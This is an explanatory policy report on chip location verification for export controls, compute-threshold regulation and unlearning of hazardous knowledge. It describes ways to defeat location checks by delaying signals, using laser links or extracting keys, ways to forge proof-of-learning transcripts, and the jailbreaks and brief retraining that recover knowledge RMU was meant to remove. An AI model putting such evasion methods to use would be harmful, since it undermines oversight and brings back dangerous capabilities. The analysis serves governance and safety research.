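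Indirect internet routes also limit where landmarks are useful. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, a 356-millisecond round trip shows only that two places are within 35,600 km of each other, which is true of any two places on Earth. Landmarks therefore need to be in the same region as the chips, and preferably inside data centres with direct connections.

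### Satellites, inspectors and signed statements

Satellite positioning is accurate to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But the receiver needs a clear signal, which it is unlikely to get among the metal racks of a data centre. The method also relies on the chip to report its own position, and anyone who can feed the receiver a false signal can make it report the wrong place. IAPS cites a research team that built the equipment to do this for about $200. Internet addresses, another way to locate a chip, are also easy to disguise.

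An inspector on site can see a chip that is switched off or disconnected, which no signal can reveal. But each visit takes staff time and travel, and shows only where the chip was that day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that visits must be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because an owner who is warned can rearrange the site before the auditors arrive.

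The cheapest method is attestation, in which the customer signs a statement saying where the chips are. It works for chips without an internet connection and takes an honest customer almost no effort. By itself, it doesn't reveal whether a customer is lying.

### How to cheat the clock

Someone can hide a chip's location by delaying its replies. IAPS cites experiments in which added delays shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of going undetected. This works against systems that combine many delays into an estimated position. A strict time limit defeats it, because a chip that answers late fails the check.

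Speeding up the replies is harder. A smuggler could cut the 24 milliseconds from Shanghai to Osaka considerably by leasing a private fibre line, which avoids the congestion of the public internet. But the cities are about 1,360 km apart, and light in fibre still needs almost 7 milliseconds to travel that far, so the calculated limit would still include Shanghai. To beat the limit, the signal has to travel faster than light does in glass. A laser signal through air or space, for instance, travels at close to 300 km per millisecond. It could arrive in about 4.5 milliseconds, and the formula would wrongly place the chip within about 900 km of Osaka. Regulators could guard against this by using the higher speed in the formula, but IAPS expected that chips that were where they should be would then often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time.

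A skilled attacker might avoid the timing problem by extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in an ordinary computer in Tokyo, which would then answer on time while the chip works in Shanghai. Attackers could also hack the landmarks, which are ordinary servers. IAPS concluded that motivated and sophisticated opponents could probably get around the system, but that it would still be useful, much as a spam filter is useful although some spam gets through.

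### The claims from 2024 to 2026

IAPS concluded in 2024 that delay-based checks seemed "both feasible and relatively cheap" to add to chips in the near future. A software update might be enough, because Nvidia's chips already had security modules that could store a key and sign messages. IAPS estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It also listed remaining work, including the detailed cryptographic design and the choice of who would run the system.

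In May 2025, eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act to make such checks mandatory (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Its supporters, including Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, said the technology for the checks existed. Reuters also reported that month that it existed, but that nobody had put it into broad use. Two sources told Reuters that Google was already tracking the AI chips in its own data centres for security purposes, which is the easiest case because Google controls both the chips and the buildings.

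Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* replied that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale", because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. It also made a separate and better argument, that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

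Nvidia's public objection that summer was that such controls were undesirable. Its chief security officer wrote that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand for Backdoors in AI Chips*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds that the bill doesn't require a kill switch and that companies would keep the location data to themselves unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

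The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, came out against the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account of the industry's view on 12 November, when he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and quotes Foster's version of their reaction, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in people believing the measures are feasible. Even if his account is accurate, it shows only that Nvidia thought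 it could build the mechanism. Smaller chip designers might find that harder, and the mechanism might still miss smugglers.

### What "feasible and appropriate" would require

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require that exported chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them. Foster's original plan gave the department six months. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", a second limit alongside the "feasible and appropriate" test.

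Despite its name, the mechanism does not have to be on the chip. Periodic on-site audits, company attestations and timed signals all count, and the department decides which to require. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents the audits as a way to accommodate data centres kept offline for security reasons.

This flexibility weakens the industry's objection. Companies already know how to inspect a warehouse, so they can hardly claim that no feasible method exists. The feasibility requirement matters mainly if the department chooses timed signals. The dispute would then be about what engineers could do on the day the bill became law, so every working system that appears before then makes it harder to argue that signals are infeasible.

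In early December, Congress was close to deciding whether to add chip export measures to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers had moved in July to include three such measures, a move Beijing condemned (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the package. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding chip restrictions on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export bills, and that leaders expected to release the package within days. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so whatever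 goes into it will very likely become law. The wording could still change until the text comes out.

### What Nvidia built

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration of delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, which engineers carried out without waiting for the law. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer at Rambus, a company that designs security hardware, called the problem of making the signals trustworthy "solvable".

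In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor the health and performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Three months later, the industry association called tracking potentially infeasible.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool was optional for its first year. On 30 November 2026, a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced Congress over smuggling, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into audits by the Bureau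 of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customer sites in person after delivery.

The order shows how a seller can get customers to adopt the tool, since a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips has little choice. Some customers may welcome it. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would gladly promise to use the tool if that helped get its customers approved. He was less happy that new American rules had added a layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening.

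*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that after about 11 hours of questions at the hearings, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he told senators on 3 December that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". His testimony partly supports both camps, because Nvidia now treats location checks as a working product but doesn't expect them to solve the problem.

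### CSET's assessment and the question of cost

In September 2026, three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the available methods in *Tracking AI Chips*. They judged each method by whether others can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well it resists tampering and how often it can be repeated. They rated timed signals and physical inspections as the most feasible. They also rated timed signals as more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and inspections in which the owner mails in a chip. Timed signals cost less than site visits and scale better.

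CSET recommends using the two together, with signals producing leads and inspectors following them up. Companies would choose their own methods at first, so that industry could test them, and BIS would decide after a trial period whether to mandate one. A single body would keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Otherwise, a resale could leave nobody responsible for noticing that a chip had gone missing. CSET also wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's arrangement doesn't meet this standard, because Nvidia both supplies the tool and profits from selling the chips.

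CSET expects location checks to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". But it warns that the methods have "significant shortcomings" that limit their net value and have received too little attention in the debate.

"Non-trivial" suggests a higher cost than the "relatively cheap" of 2024, partly because the two estimates cover different things. IAPS estimated that a landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures "extremely tentative". At those prices, 40 landmarks would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years, which fits the claim of less than $1 million. Over five years, the upper figure rises to about $1.4 million. These sums cover only servers, while CSET's system also needs inspectors, an independent operator, a record of where each chip should be, and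 someone to investigate each suspicious reading.

Location checks might be worth paying for even if they cost far more than IAPS estimated. A system that cost a hundred times the estimate would cost a third as much as the chips in the Russian deal, which were worth $300 million. The strongest doubts about location checks are therefore about how many smugglers they would catch.

### Chips that never answer

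A chip can answer a landmark only if it has an outside connection, and smugglers can run a cluster on a closed network where the chips communicate only with one another. They can also leave Nvidia's monitoring software off, since the order binds the cloud companies that deal openly with Nvidia. Avellar's later IAPS guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that delay-based checks reveal little before the chips are installed. A crate that disappears between the port and the data centre has sent no signals. For chips in transit, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American officials used a cruder method, secretly placing tracking devices in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion.

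If the law requires every exported chip to report regularly, a chip that stops reporting is suspicious. How suspicious depends on how many chips stop for innocent reasons, such as faults, storage or networks that their owners isolate on purpose. Suppose that a million chips have to report and 1% of them don't for reasons like these. If smugglers have taken another 8,000, then 18,000 chips are not reporting and 44% of them are smuggled. If the innocent rate is 3%, the smuggled share falls to 21%. Smuggled chips probably tend to stop reporting in batches from the same order, which would make them easier to identify. Somebody still has to visit the address, and BIS has few people to send.

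A stricter design would make the chip stop working unless it could prove its location. IAPS discussed this option in 2024 and compared it to printer cartridges that work only in one region. It would prevent smugglers from using chips they keep offline, unless they could disable the lock. Foster says he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. This change would improve robustness the most, but it is also the one industry is most likely to resist, because it is close to the kill switch that Nvidia refuses to build.

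Location checks also can't show who is using a chip over the internet. A Chinese company can rent legally exported chips in Malaysia. Scott complained of this at the Senate hearing, citing reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The US government addressed the problem separately with the remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Martin, it requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide.

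### Scoring the location claims

| Claim | Customer who cooperates | Smuggler who keeps chips offline |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based checks are feasible in software (IAPS, 2024) | Borne out by the H100 demonstration | True of a different question: a disconnected chip can't reply |
| A system would cost under $1 million for several years (IAPS, 2024) | Still open | True of a different question: catching smugglers also takes inspectors |
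| The technology exists (the bill's supporters, 2025) | Borne out | True of a different question, for the same reason as the first claim |
| Tracking is not feasible at scale (Tech Policy Press) | Refuted for location; borne out for who uses the chip | Borne out |
| Tracking is "potentially infeasible" (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2026) | Refuted, if it means that companies can't build it | Still open |
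| Location checks would produce useful leads at a feasible cost (CSET, 2026) | Still open | Still open |

The association's phrase needs the most careful assessment because its three adjectives are not equally accurate. Network researchers have estimated the positions of computers from signal delays since at least 2004, so only the application to exported chips was new. "Untested" was and still is a fair description of a national system facing real smugglers. "Potentially infeasible" is so hedged that no event could strictly refute it. But a legislator would have read it as a doubt about engineering, and that doubt was out of date when the association wrote the phrase, because one of its own members had already released a tool that could show which country a chip was in.

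## Measuring and reporting the compute used to train models

Location checks can show where a chip is, but not what it computes. Since 2023 governments have tried to learn about this by asking AI developers how much arithmetic they used to train a model. Developers measure this training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A law can set a compute threshold and require anyone who trains a model above it to notify the authorities and test the model for dangers.

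Measuring training compute has proved easier than verifying what developers report. A developer can calculate a good estimate before training starts, but regulators have no proven way to catch a determined developer who gives a false figure. Training compute has also become a weaker guide to what a model can do.

### How to count the operations

For a language model, the usual rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

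where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to correct the parameter.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in American rules. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

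A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 10^15 operations per second. If 16,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed, the same training run would take about 65 days. A company has to plan all these quantities before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

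Some model designs make the compute count ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the model. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP using the parameters active per token and 6 × 10^25 using all of them, and these results fall on opposite sides of the European threshold. The chips perform only the smaller number of operations, but a rule has to specify that only active parameters count.

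### The claims of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. In 2024, the EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25.

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They called training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They defended it only as a first filter, and wrote that thresholds "are not sufficient" on their own. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* was less guarded. It said the "simple" answer was for regulators to focus on the most advanced models and use compute to identify them.

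Hooker (2024) replied in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of the argument was that small models were overtaking big ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B. By the formula, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training Llama on 15 trillion took 7 × 10^23, about a fifth as much.

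Hooker also objected that no government had justified its threshold or said precisely what to count. The biological threshold had both problems. One protein model had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to each year's models, combined with other measures of risk.

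### What happened to the thresholds

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before any publicly known model had crossed its general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The first model to exceed that threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate, was xAI's Grok-3, which came out the following month (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

State laws still use the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that number, including operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small companies would be exempt from them even if training at this scale became cheap. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test.

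In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold and keep records of how it estimated the compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines answered much of Hooker's complaint about vagueness. They include pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the count, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Estimates must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, so the margin matters only for models close to the threshold.

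The level of the threshold has caused more trouble than counting compute. The *AI Act* lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation. By July 2025, France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Nine months later, the Commission still had not committed to a revision, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently under review".

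### How many models cross, and who reports

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. The 33 come from 12 developers. That is within the range assumed by the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for these models, who said in a statement collected among the *AI Act Documents* that they expected only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

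The number of models above a given compute threshold is growing quickly because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. Epoch AI's central projection in May 2025 was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

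These counts rely heavily on guesswork because developers publish so little. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 figures as high-precision and took only one, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer's announcement. Where a company disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 2 × 10^25 could therefore fall just below the European threshold. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades leading developers on what they disclose, found that their average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Training compute was among the subjects they were most secretive about.

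Regulators may know more than the public. The EU's AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026, the office has also been able to demand information, demand access to models and fine companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

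### Catching a false count

These powers should work fairly well against an ordinary company. A large training run leaves a record in chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices, and many employees know about it, so hiding one would require extensive fraud. But a government can't demand these records from a rival state it suspects of secret training.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system meant to work even against state hackers. Each AI chip would, at random moments, save a copy of the part of the model in its memory and record a short digital fingerprint of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, check them for tampering, and ask for a transcript that explains each fingerprint. An international register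 of chip owners would prevent anyone from secretly stockpiling chips.

Shavit claimed that a body about the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. His estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Finishing a 10^25 FLOP run in 30 days would take about 1,270 of these chips, or one in 7,900. Each chip used would have a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint in that time. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one chip that holds a fingerprint, inspectors would need to examine about 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. For 10^26 FLOP runs, about 23 inspectors would be enough, because ten times as many chips would hold a fingerprint.

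The arithmetic is sound, but Shavit listed several unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. There was also no easy way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Above all, the system needs a reliable way to check that a transcript is genuine.

Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had designed a check of this kind so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only a few segments. It starts from a saved version of the model, W_i, trains for k steps on the data listed in the transcript, and accepts the segment if

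‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

Here W_(i+k) is the next version in the transcript, W′_(i+k) is the version the verifier obtained, and ε is a small tolerance, needed because hardware noise prevents exact repetition. Jia and colleagues argued that forgeries would generally fail the check or require at least as much computation as honest training.

Others broke the scheme within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that a forger who has the finished model and its training data can alter the data slightly, so that a single training step appears to lead from a model trained with little compute to the finished one. A 2022 follow-up reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

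Shavit's system needs something even harder to forge, because the cheat in his scenario ran the real training and so knows the true transcript. The cheat may also be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training cost. Later in 2023 Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed "proof-of-training-data", a set of tests that caught all the attacks known from the earlier papers. For example, a model tends to memorize data it has just been trained on, so a verifier can check whether each saved version has memorized the right data. But the tests might not catch new attacks. Cryptographic methods could offer stronger guarantees, but Shavit judged them far too slow for the largest models. In 2025 Reuel and colleagues still listed proof of learning and the verification of training data and computing workloads as open problems.

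### Compute and danger

Even an honest count of training compute is useful only if it indicates a model's capabilities. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, weakened that connection. It was trained to reason at length before answering, and did much better than GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that this reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have brought negligible gains. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, add 10% for reasoning training, and still finish below the European threshold.

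Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU's broad definition captures some of this work, but it can't include the compute used to run the finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this additional compute could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. An older model such as GPT-4, however, might waste most of the extra compute. If a threshold included the compute used to run a model, whether the model crossed it would depend partly on how people used the model.

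A fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer exceptional, while some capable models stay below it. A higher threshold would catch fewer unexceptional models but miss more capable ones, so the Commission can't fix both errors just by changing the number.

### Scoring the compute claims

| Claim | What it concerns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can measure training compute early (Heim and Koessler) | Counting | Borne out |
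| The rules do not specify what to count (Hooker) | Counting | Overtaken by events in the EU: the 2025 guidelines |
| An IAEA-sized body could monitor runs of 10^25 FLOP (Shavit) | Catching a false count | Still open: nobody has a secure way to check transcripts |
| Forging a proof of learning saves no work (Jia and colleagues) | Catching a false count | Refuted |
| Compute is the most suitable first filter (Heim and Koessler) | Tracking danger | Borne out for finding leading developers up to mid-2025; still open since then |
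| Thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk (Hooker) | Tracking danger | Still open |

Hooker's prediction is the hardest to score, because Hooker gave no date and didn't specify how much risk a threshold must remove to succeed. Events have supported the reasoning behind it, since o1 and its successors gained much of their ability in ways that add little to training compute. But the prediction itself has hardly been tested, because a new president revoked the American order before its general threshold affected any known model, and by December 2026 the EU had been able to enforce its rules for only four months.

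## Removing dangerous knowledge from trained models

Unlearning is meant to make a trained model less dangerous by removing certain knowledge from it. In 2024 researchers reported that they had removed much of the knowledge about biological weapons and cyberattacks from several models. Later tests showed that most of this knowledge was still in the models and that a little retraining could bring it back.

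This matters much less for a model that stays on a company's own computers than for one that anyone can download. For downloadable models, the most promising results by December 2026 came from keeping the knowledge out of the training data.

### Why developers want models to forget

Researchers first took up unlearning because of privacy laws in the European Union and California. A company that has trained a model on someone's records can't just delete them from the model, because training spreads the influence of each document over billions of parameters. It could retrain from scratch without the records, but this costs as much as the first training run. Unlearning should give much the same result for a fraction of the price. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) notes that researchers have since also applied it to copyright infringement and harmful content.

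Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place, and people keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. Researchers therefore began trying to remove weapons knowledge from models so that jailbreaks couldn't extract it.

These purposes require different kinds of forgetting. A privacy request specifies which records to remove. A copyright holder mainly wants the model to stop reproducing a text. The MUSE benchmark, described in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), therefore measures word-for-word recall of Harry Potter books and BBC articles separately from knowledge of their content. A developer worried about weapons has to remove a whole field of knowledge without a complete list of the facts in it, while preserving the neighbouring fields that doctors and security engineers rely on.

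### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Unlearning has removed that answer only if the model's weights would now look the same, apart from random variation in training, in a world where the right answer was 1949. In symbols,

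I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the correct answer. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still reveal something about the answer, unlearning has only hidden it.

Hiding dangerous knowledge may be enough for a hosted model, which runs on the company's computers. Users send it text through an interface, and the company can screen that text with a misuse classifier. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it a little further on their own data), but the company can apply unlearning again before deploying the result.

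Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and run it without filters. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) concludes that there are few ways to defend such models and many ways to compromise their safety. Developers therefore need to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, or at least hide it so that it is very hard to recover.

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and a method for reducing that knowledge in models. The first version of the test had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous material, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks the background a weapon-maker would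 need. Building a weapon also takes planning and reasoning, so a model with a high score may still be unable to help.

The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes on to the next layer. It needs a collection of "forget" text, such as biology papers related to the test questions, and a collection of harmless "retain" text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. It also needs a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. The software picks a random direction u at the start, keeps it fixed, and then adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

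L = ‖h − c·u‖² + α‖g − g₀‖²

Here h and g are the model's activations on a piece of forget text and a piece of retain text, and g₀ is the frozen copy's activations on the same retain text. The constant c sets the size of the target vector, and α sets the weight given to retain text.

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers can't use. The second term penalises any change to the activations on harmless text. Suppose each word produced only two activations, instead of thousands, and the target c·u was (3.9, 5.2). If the activations on a hazardous word are (3, 1), the first term is 0.9² + 4.2², or about 18.5. With an α of 1,200, which Li and colleagues used for one of their models, a shift of just 0.1 in one activation on a harmless word adds 1,200 × 0.1², or 12. Training can therefore change the activations a lot on hazardous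 text but only slightly on harmless text.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a standard test that covers 57 subjects and on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
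| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU removed 79% to 89% of each model's above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most two points. On Zephyr-7B, the best of three rival methods reduced the biology score only to 43.8% and lowered the MMLU score by almost seven points.

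The damage to neighbouring subjects was greater than the overall MMLU score suggests. Scores for college biology changed little, but those for virology and computer security fell sharply. In a separate trial, Li and colleagues made Zephyr-7B unlearn law. They had wanted to keep its score on jurisprudence, but it fell from 71% to 37%.

The low WMDP scores may also be weaker evidence of removed knowledge than they seem. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that had never learned the biology but still understood the questions might therefore score above 31%. RMU probably scrambles the model's processing whenever such a topic comes up, rather than deleting particular facts.

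### Early claims of success

The first widely discussed claim concerned a harmless subject, the Harry Potter books. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (October 2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft described a method, which they called "approximate unlearning", for making a language model forget the books. The method estimates what the model would have written if it had never encountered them, and trains it to write that instead. The altered model called Potter "a British actor, writer, and director" and said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

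The model failed some simple retests. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was, the model correctly described him as a character in J.K. Rowling's novels. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) also describes recovering information in several ways, one of which, according to Deeb and Roger, was to change the format of the questions. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another reply, states in its subtitle that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported".

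The Center for AI Safety wrote on its project website, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether" and that even jailbreaking then fails to bring it out. It based this claim on CUT, an early version of the method that Li and colleagues later simplified into RMU.

The evidence for this was thin. Li and colleagues tested one question from each of two fields, using a program to search for a jailbreak. The program succeeded against the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They also tried to read the answers directly from the model's activations with simple classifiers, which did little better than guessing.

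The paper by Li and colleagues was more cautious than the website. They reported that further training on cybersecurity text restored the model's score, and they concluded that RMU does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. They had designed the method for hosted models, whose owners control the weights.

### What brief retraining brought back

Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and had a model unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. The retraining can't teach the model those 157 facts, so any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge that the unlearning failed to remove.

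The study's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original scores 75% and the unlearned model 66%, the recovery rate is 88%. That was the lowest rate in the study for facts learned in the model's original training, across RMU and two other methods, when unlearning reduced accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The tests included questions from WMDP. Stronger unlearning, which did more damage to other abilities, often failed too.

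The result was very different for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years of invented people and then had it unlearn them. RMU again did little more than hide the facts, but with the other two methods the recovery rate stayed below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of at least 25%, so these methods came close to real removal. This casts doubt on benchmarks that test unlearning on made-up facts taught just beforehand, since such facts seem much easier to remove than the knowledge that worries governments.

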